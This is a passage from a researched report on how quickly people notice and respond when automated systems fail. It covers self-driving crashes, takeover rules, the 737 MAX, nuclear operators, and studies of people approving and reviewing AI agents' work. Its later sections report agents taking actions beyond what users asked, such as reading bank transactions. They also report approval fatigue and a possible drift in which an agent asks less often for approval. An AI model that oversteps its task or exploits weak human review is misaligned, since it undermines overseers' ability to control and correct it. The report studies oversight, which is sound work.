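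The NTSB described the safety driver's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had placed her phone in the console before setting off, and it streamed a television show throughout the trip. This was a choice, so over-reliance describes it better than the gradual loss of vigilance that Mackworth measured. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened.

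In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber's checks of in-car video caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy, although the company checked infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection, since a second person could have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

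### Tesla Autopilot

Drivers of ordinary cars with automated steering have also missed hazards that were in plain view for several seconds. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles (*PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*). Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds, according to Fortune (2022). Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash.

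The regulator later examined many more crashes in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For 109 frontal crashes from 2018 to 2022, it had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

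Drivers needed some of this time to stop. At 60 mph, a car braking at 0.7 g has to start about two seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary object. A hazard visible for five seconds therefore leaves about three to notice it and start braking. Even so, drivers in more than half of these crashes had longer than AASHTO's 2.5 seconds. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

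These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who noticed in time, so they can't show what share of Autopilot users would overlook a hazard. They do show that a driver can have 10 seconds or more to respond and still not do so, and giving such a driver a few more seconds would not necessarily help.

NHTSA also identified 55 crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the automated steering by accident without noticing. The system was designed so that turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automated steering but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while drifting out of its lane. In 43 of these cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

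Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation but opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the updated software had also crashed.

### California's disengagement reports

Test drivers in California appear to take over in less than a second on average. Companies that test automated cars there must report disengagements, in which automated driving ends because of a fault or because the safety driver steps in. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, calculated an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds from the early reports. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, found an average of 0.85 seconds. Their data covered 5,328 disengagements over 1.1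 million miles, although not every report included a reaction time. The two results are not fully independent, because they use some of the same reports.

The averages are less than a third of the 2.72 seconds that drivers needed in take-over experiments. They are weak evidence of how long drivers take to notice a fault without a warning, because a fault that neither the car nor the driver detects doesn't produce a disengagement. Suppose that 95 faults trigger an alert and drivers respond after 0.8 seconds, while five others trigger no alert and go unnoticed for 30 seconds each. The average delay across all 100 faults would be 2.3 seconds, but the average in a log of responses to alerts would be 0.8 seconds.

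Under California's original rules, companies reported the time between the driver being alerted to a technology failure and taking control. If the driver acts without an alert, the company has to choose when to start timing, and it may not know when the problem first became visible. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact and the safety driver steered 0.02 seconds before it, so by California's definition the reaction time would be about 0.18 seconds. That would count as exceptionally fast, even though the crash is one of the best-documented failures of human supervision.

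Safety drivers also differ from the public. Uber's safety drivers trained for at least three weeks, including practice with dummies that moved like pedestrians. The company told them to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and their foot over the brake. Drivers in that position can take over very quickly once they decide to, and the sub-second averages probably mostly measure the time between that decision and the takeover.

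Dixit and colleagues found that safety drivers took longer to react as they covered more automated miles, and suggested that growing trust was the reason. That would fit the research on over-reliance, but the reports aren't enough to rule out other explanations. For example, drivers may have faced different kinds of fault as the technology improved.

Researchers can't settle the question with newer reports. California revised its testing rules in 2018, and the standard disengagement form now records who ended automated driving, where and why, but not how long the driver took. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed further changes in 2025 that focus more on system failures and cars that get stuck.

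### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people who can advise the vehicles remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long it takes for a person to begin responding after a vehicle asks for help, and then for the vehicle to carry out the instruction. Most of the figures he received cover only the network delay, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote assistant. The table gives the one-way delays from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office.

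| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | not published |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not published | not published |

The human delay is almost certainly much longer than the network delay. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to describe the whole process publicly, and in its letter to the senator (published with those of Aurora and the other companies, 2026) it gives the average time from request to answer only as "a matter of seconds". That time includes the network delay in both directions and the time an assistant takes to review the situation and reply. If the total were five seconds, a round trip to Waymo's overseas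 centres would account for half a second, and moving the work to the United States would save 0.2 seconds.

Markey's office emphasises the network delay, citing research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That limit applies to someone steering in real time. Waymo's assistants only give advice, and the car keeps driving while it waits. Tesla lets its assistants drive a car remotely as a last resort, but at no more than 10 mph.

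Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. The longer an answer takes, the more likely the car is to have already resolved the request, so even a precise average of completed answers would leave out many slow responses and be too short.

Averages also hide the delays that occur when many cars request help at once. Review latency, the time from a request for a person's decision to the decision itself, includes time spent waiting in a queue that can grow quickly. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first, and the company later acknowledged that the surge in requests had caused a backlog and delays.

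Remote assistants also do little to catch silent failures. Waymo says its assistants don't watch cars for signs of trouble and respond only when a car requests help. Tesla's assistants watch a queue of requests and can't connect to a car at will. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but get involved in a car's decisions only after it requests help. If a car misjudges a situation without registering any uncertainty, nothing prompts it to send a request.

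Companies argue that safety doesn't depend on a quick answer. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. This is a sensible way to allow for slow human responses, as long as the vehicle detects that it needs help and doesn't act on bad advice. Faster replies don't prevent errors caused by bad advice. According to Markey's office, for example, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

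## How do rules turn human response times into required windows?

Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

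Aviation and nuclear power rules also set windows, from a few seconds to half an hour. The length of a window matters less than what the designer assumes will happen during it. Some rules assume the person does nothing until the window ends, while others assume the person has fixed the problem by then.

### The request to resume driving

The car keeps driving while the take-over request is active. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. It has to make the request more insistent within four seconds, and it immediately suspends any film or game on its built-in screens. It has no control over a magazine or a handheld phone, and handheld devices slowed drivers' responses considerably in take-over experiments.

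If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes to reach somewhere safer. The driver can take over at any point before it stops.

The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it starts braking, and a manufacturer may choose a longer wait. The driver can still take over after braking begins. With a ten-second wait, a driver who needs 12 seconds finds the car already braking, which is unpleasant and might surprise the traffic behind, but is much better than having nobody driving.

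If a handover is planned, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed travels 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 while braking at 4 metres per second squared. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, or 19 seconds before the car would come to rest. At 60 km/h, the limit in the original version of the regulation, 201 metres is enough. The amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h in 2023 left the ten-second wait unchanged.

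Other events leave less time for a warning. When the car meets roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must request a takeover as soon as it detects them, and there may be less than ten seconds left. The system must handle whatever happens in the meantime, including by emergency braking. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin its fallback manoeuvre at once. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they treat this way.

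The clause that sets the ten-second minimum doesn't cite an experiment or specify what share of drivers should be able to respond in time. Going by the take-over experiments, ten seconds is enough for most alert drivers to touch the controls, but probably not for all of them to understand the traffic around them.

The regulation has separate rules for sleeping and absent drivers. The car must monitor signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have indicated availability in the last 30 seconds. It then sounds or shows a warning, and within 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over. If a manufacturer used the longest intervals allowed for both steps, a driver who fell asleep could go 55 seconds without responding before the car began to stop. This is acceptable only if the automation can drive safely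 for that long.

### The new rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of what will be Regulation 185 to governments on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

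Regulation 157 will remain, but a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems that regulators have already approved under the new rules, so a manufacturer could choose to follow either Regulation 157 or the new rules.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This lets a manufacturer fit its windows to its own system, which is reasonable because a single number would have to cover everything from a traffic jam to driving at 130 km/h. However, the reliability of an approval then depends on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence about how people respond.

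That evidence could come from only a few people. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on what counts as sufficient testing of the fall-back response. The revised text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), calls for manufacturers to justify the number and choice of scenarios, but drops references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Small samples can miss rare failures. If 30 people all respond in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. A manufacturer would need 299 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of people fail.

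### The careful and competent driver

Regulation 157 also uses human response times to determine which collisions an automated car must avoid. If a competent and careful human driver could have prevented a collision, the car should prevent it too. The regulation offers two models of this driver as guidance for cases where another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, or the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle.

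| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Timing starts, for a vehicle cutting in | When it strays 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | When a calculated risk of collision rises above zero |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | Not separate |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 6 m/s² |
| Time to reach hardest braking | 0.6 s | 0.47 s |

The first model's driver begins to brake after 1.15 seconds, close to the averages for surprised drivers in the road experiments. But the model allows more time than this when the vehicle ahead brakes, because timing starts only once that vehicle is slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared. A real driver might have noticed the braking before then.

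The second model's driver anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk, so it often starts braking early and gently. Researchers at the European Commission have published the model's code.

In an emergency stop from 60 mph, the first model's driver reacts later but brakes harder than the second's, so both would need about 283 feet from the start of timing. In Savolainen and colleagues' data on real crashes and near-crashes, the average driver needed 305 feet and the 90th-percentile driver needed 458. The reference driver therefore needs a little less distance than the average driver and much less than the slow drivers road designers plan for.

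Assuming a faster human makes a rule about preventable collisions stricter, because more collisions count as preventable, but it makes a rule about response windows weaker. Regulation 157 can therefore sensibly use about one second to judge whether a collision was preventable and ten seconds for the response window. Using the one-second figure to decide how long a supervisor needs would weaken the requirement. The regulation also expects automated cars to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

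Whether a slightly better-than-average driver is good enough is a political judgement. The new rules keep the competent and careful driver as their minimum standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). How strict this standard is depends largely on details such as when timing starts, as with Waymo's reference models.

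### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly when it certified the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed after pilots did not respond as it had assumed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both crashes began with a faulty sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took a little over nine seconds. If the pilots corrected the movement with the electric trim switches, MCAS could start again after five seconds.

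The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing's documents described four seconds as a typical reaction time. They also recorded that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, after one of the company's test pilots took that long in a simulator. The stabiliser moves about 1.1 degrees in the first four seconds of an activation and completes its full movement within ten.

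A typical response time is a poor basis for a safety case because many people take longer, which is why road designers use a high percentile of response times. Boeing needed an even higher percentile because one slow response could destroy the aircraft.

In its September 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A real failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews of the two flights therefore had several problems to recognise at once, rather than the one Boeing's test pilots had, and some of the warnings pointed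 to the wrong cause.

The Lion Air crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times but never used the switches that would have cut power to the electric trim. They responded quickly in one sense, but the four-second assumption concerned the first correction, and only cutting the power would have ended the problem. The crew flying the same aircraft the day before had cut the power, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

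The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, about 35 seconds after the first MCAS activation. By then the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They later appear to have restored electric power, and MCAS activated again. Besides reaction time, their override latency includes the time they spent diagnosing the fault, agreeing on what to do and finding that the remedy no longer worked.

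How much responsibility the crews bear is still disputed. In comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, including reducing thrust. That may be true, but it doesn't justify the original assumption, because a safety assessment has to predict what pilots will do, and both crews acted differently than Boeing predicted.

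The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make Boeing account for the effect of all possible alerts on pilots' responses, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about those responses on every large airliner. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the redesigned software compared two sensors, activated only once for each event and could no longer overpower the pilots' control column. These changes mostly reduced the need for a fast response, which was safer than relying on training to make pilots respond faster.

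### Nuclear operators

Nuclear plant designers assume that operators will do nothing for the first few minutes of an accident. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first published in 1984, sets minimum times that must pass before a safety analysis may count on an operator's action. If the action must happen sooner, the designer has to automate it.

The standard divides an event into stages. It allows time for diagnosis after the first alarm, with longer intervals for more serious and less familiar accidents. The analyst adds time for each control the operator must use, and more if someone has to leave the control room. The plant then needs time to respond; a reactor, for example, takes time to cool after a valve is opened. All these stages must end before the plant reaches a safety limit. The designer cannot assume that an operator will act sooner, although some may.

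The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same principle to particular accidents. Many reactors use cooling water containing dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. If plain water accidentally dilutes the boron, the NRC's review guidance calls for at least 15 minutes between the alarm and when the reactor is no longer safely shut down, or 30 minutes during refuelling. German rules go further and require plants to handle accidents without operator action for the first 30 minutes.

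Engineers use time-reliability curves to estimate how many crews will not have responded after a given time. The best-known curves come from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983). For a single abnormal event with a clear alarm, its standard curve gives these probabilities that the control-room team has not yet diagnosed it.

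| Time since the alarm | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

These numbers are mostly expert judgement, because nobody has watched enough crews to observe a failure that happens once in 10,000 events. The steep improvement between 10 and 30 minutes is plausible if crews keep receiving new information and checking each other's work, but it would not apply to a crew that had settled on the wrong explanation.

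Later methods draw on simulator sessions. One developed for the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, assumes that the logarithm of response time follows a normal distribution:

*P* = 1 − Φ[ln(*T*/*T*₅₀)/*σ*]

*P* is the probability that the crew has not responded in time, *T* is the time left for diagnosis after subtracting the time needed to carry out the action, and *T*₅₀ is the median response time. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *σ* measures how much response times differ between crews.

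If the median is 5 minutes and *σ* is 0.6, about 12 percent of crews will not have responded after 10 minutes and 3.4 percent after 15. Reducing *σ* to 0.4 cuts the share still to respond after 15 minutes to 0.3 percent. Making crews more consistent can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the window, which is one reason plants invest in written procedures and repeated practice. As in the take-over experiments, the probability of the slowest responses is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

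Nuclear plants check credited actions by timing them. Crews respond to a simulated accident in a full-size replica of the control room, and staff walk through tasks done elsewhere in the plant. For manual actions that back up digital safety systems, the NRC's guidance requires the crews' average time to be within the estimated time, and every crew's time plus a margin to be within the time available. NRC staff look more closely if the time needed and the time available are less than 30 minutes apart.

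This is a much stronger check than Boeing's simulator tests, because the crews face the accident's full set of alarms. But crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, and a plant can test only the accidents its engineers have thought of.

### Comparing the windows

Response windows in ordinary software are seldom based on published response times. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) list 19 documented windows, from about a tenth of a second to parry a blow in a video game to two minutes to log in to a server. They compiled the list to find out when AI agents that operate a computer screen would be too slow, so it is a convenience sample and not a review of safety practice. Seven of the windows are the time a notification stays on the screen. Only one, the ten-second minimum for automated lane keeping, comes from a vehicle, and none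 comes from aviation or nuclear power.

The table combines three windows from their list with those described above.

| Window | Share of people it covers | Expected alert | Source of the number | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road design, 2.5 s | At least 90% of alert drivers | None; the hazard is visible | Convention, later supported by experiments | The car may hit the obstacle |
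| Lane keeping, at least 10 s | Not stated | A request that becomes more insistent | None given in the clause | The car stops itself |
| 737 MAX, 4 s | A typical pilot | Unexpected movement of the controls | Guidance, and tests without the other alarms | MCAS keeps pushing the nose down |
| Boron dilution, 15 min | Not stated | An alarm | Regulatory judgement; plants time their crews | The reactor may restart |
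| Diagnosis curve, 30 min | 99.9% of crews | A clear alarm | Mostly expert judgement | The accident continues, unless automation stops it |
| Website session, at least 20 s to extend | Almost all users | A warning on the screen | Clinical experience and other guidelines | The session ends |
| Duo login approval, 60 s | Not stated | A phone notification | Not stated | The login fails |
| OpenSSH login, 120 s | Not stated | A login prompt | Not stated | The server disconnects |

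The windows leave very different margins over a typical response time. Road design allows about twice the average response time of a surprised driver, and automated lane keeping allows almost four times the average response time in take-over experiments. Boeing left no margin because it assumed the typical response time.

How much margin a response window needs depends largely on what happens if the person doesn't respond. If a login request times out, the user is annoyed and tries again, so nobody needs to know the 99th percentile of response times. The same is almost true of automated lane keeping, where the car stops if the driver doesn't respond, although stopping in a motorway lane carries some risk. The 737 MAX had both the shortest margin and the worst result of a slow response, and a table like this would have made that obvious.

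The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the website rule, explains that 20 seconds is enough for almost all users to press a switch, including people with disabilities that affect movement. It also acknowledges that some users would fail however long they had. Some drivers would also fail to respond however long they had, so past a certain point, a longer window helps only if it gives another person or a system time to act.

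### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, decide not to use the system's output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also warns against over-reliance on the system (automation bias). It sets no time limit for detecting a problem or intervening. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so companies and the bodies that write technical standards have to work out how quickly a person should be able to notice a problem and stop the system.

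A company can install a working stop button without knowing whether anyone would press it in time. A single time limit would make little sense for a law that covers both exam scoring and border control, but the Act could have required companies to state how long an overseer needs, how long the system allows and how they measured both.

In 2026 the EU postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

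Many AI agents may also fall outside it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that an agent is high-risk only if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas or it is part of a regulated product. An agent that writes software or manages a company's orders would not usually count as high-risk, even if it could do serious damage within seconds. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that companies build to work largely without people.

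## How long do people take to review or interrupt AI agents?

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, typically works for about 45 seconds before returning control to its user. Agents like this use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and editing code. Some stop at approval gates until a person agrees to the next action, while others act without asking as a person monitors them and can interrupt.

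Studies have measured how often people approve and interrupt AI agents' actions, and how long agents' work waits for review. None of these studies timed how long a person takes to stop an agent after it makes a visible mistake.

### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works on each turn, across all interactive use. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, according to an extract in the newsletter Latent Space.

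By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic says people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users who have reached 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

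Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed, which would explain both trends. Users who must approve each action can refuse one they dislike, but without that step they can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more occasions to interrupt. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that they are more watchful.

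You can't tell from an interruption rate how many errors people catch. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 percent of turns and users interrupt in 9 percent. The users could be catching nine in ten errors, or missing them all and interrupting to add instructions they forgot. Anthropic's study doesn't measure how long a user takes to notice an error. Measuring that would require knowing when each error first became visible.

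### Reviewing agents' code

Many software teams check an agent's work after it has finished. The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, and a reviewer approves it, asks for changes or just comments.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether reviewers become less careful with experience. Their data covered pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had submitted to fairly popular public projects over about seven months in 2025. They compared the earlier and later reviews of each of the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these requests, a total of 11,429 reviews.

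| Measure | Periods compared | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that approve the change | First and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that ask for changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | First and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |
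| Median review latency | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of reviews, while comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Review latency became about 3.5 times as long. About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

Review latency runs from when the agent opens the pull request to when the person submits a review, so it includes nights, meetings and time spent on other requests. If a reviewer cuts the time spent reading a change from 20 minutes to 10, a latency of 13.5 hours falls by only about 1 percent. A second review of the same pull request has a longer latency than the first, even if the reviewer spends only a minute on it.

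Yu and colleagues believe reviewers are spending less time reading code while requests wait longer in a queue. That is plausible, but they did not measure reading time, and the latency figures would be much the same if reviewers were reading more carefully.

### Is habituation the cause?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have good reason to trust the agents more, a growing backlog may push them towards approval, or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after seeing many harmless changes. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (rank correlation −0.56). They argue that if only trust had grown, reviewers would approve more but still inspect the code as closely.

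This argument is weak because the number of comments depends on how much is wrong with the code as well as on how closely the reviewer looks. If agents write better code, an equally careful reviewer will approve more of it and comment less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that the agents were updated during 2025.

Several checks narrow the possibilities:

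- **Size of the changes.** The median size of a pull request stayed about the same, so reviewers were not simply approving smaller changes. Size says little about quality, however.
- **Experience or date.** The researchers estimated separately for each reviewer how approval changed with experience and with the calendar. It rose with experience for 65 percent of reviewers and with the date for 46 percent. This suggests that experience matters more, but the two rise together and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so they are hard to separate. Experience could also improve the code itself, if the people who review an agent's work also write its instructions and get better at it.
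- **Different agents.** Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about 9 or 10 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex alike. Improvement in a single agent can't explain that, but improvement in all three could.
- **Human authors.** In the same projects, approval of pull requests from people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agents' requests rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. Reviewers were therefore not becoming lenient towards everyone. But if teams gave agents more of the routine work and kept the difficult work for people, the two rates would also move apart.

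Broader data suggest that reviewers are scrutinising human code less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, to about the same rate with or without traceable AI use. Some of the code without traceable AI use may still have come from AI tools. Even so, getting used to agents probably doesn't explain why people comment less on each other's work, whereas a heavier workload could reduce comments on both human and AI code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common.

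*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this increase at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

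| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers don't seem to have stopped trying. The share of pull requests that received a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. That is slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, which did not extend to much of the additional code.

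He and colleagues also compared each developer's AI-authored pull requests with their others from the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored requests received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merge. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers had become especially careless about AI code. Workload explains these results better than habituation, although overworked reviewers may well develop bad habits.

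The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they can't rule out undiscovered defects. They also don't show that light human review is enough, because automated reviewers were checking most of the code by then.

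### Approving individual actions

Permission prompts call for much faster decisions than code review does. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems asked people to approve actions as the agent worked. They note that a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long people take to review each action. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group had to approve every action. For another group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and passed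 the other ten to the participant.

The first group spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. The second spent 120.0 seconds on ten prompts, or 12 seconds each. If both groups took equally long over the ten prompts they shared, the first group averaged less than 3 seconds on each of the eight routine ones. These times leave out the delay before someone sees a prompt, because the participants were already at the screen and had nothing else to do.

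Participants decided quickly and often approved actions that exceeded the task. The first group approved 40 percent of these actions, and the second approved 46 percent. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they set 81 percent to "ask". When the assistant then asked about an action that exceeded the task, they approved it 67 percent of the time. Writing the rules and answering the prompts took them 128.8 seconds on average, which was not reliably faster than approving every action.

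Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In the first group, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the group's approval rate falls to 32 percent. The participants had no real money or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home.

Professional developers report similar habits with real agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to how closely someone checks the agent's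 actions. A command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them read prompts more carefully.

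Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired of being asked. An agent that learns from those approvals to ask less often could stop showing important prompts.

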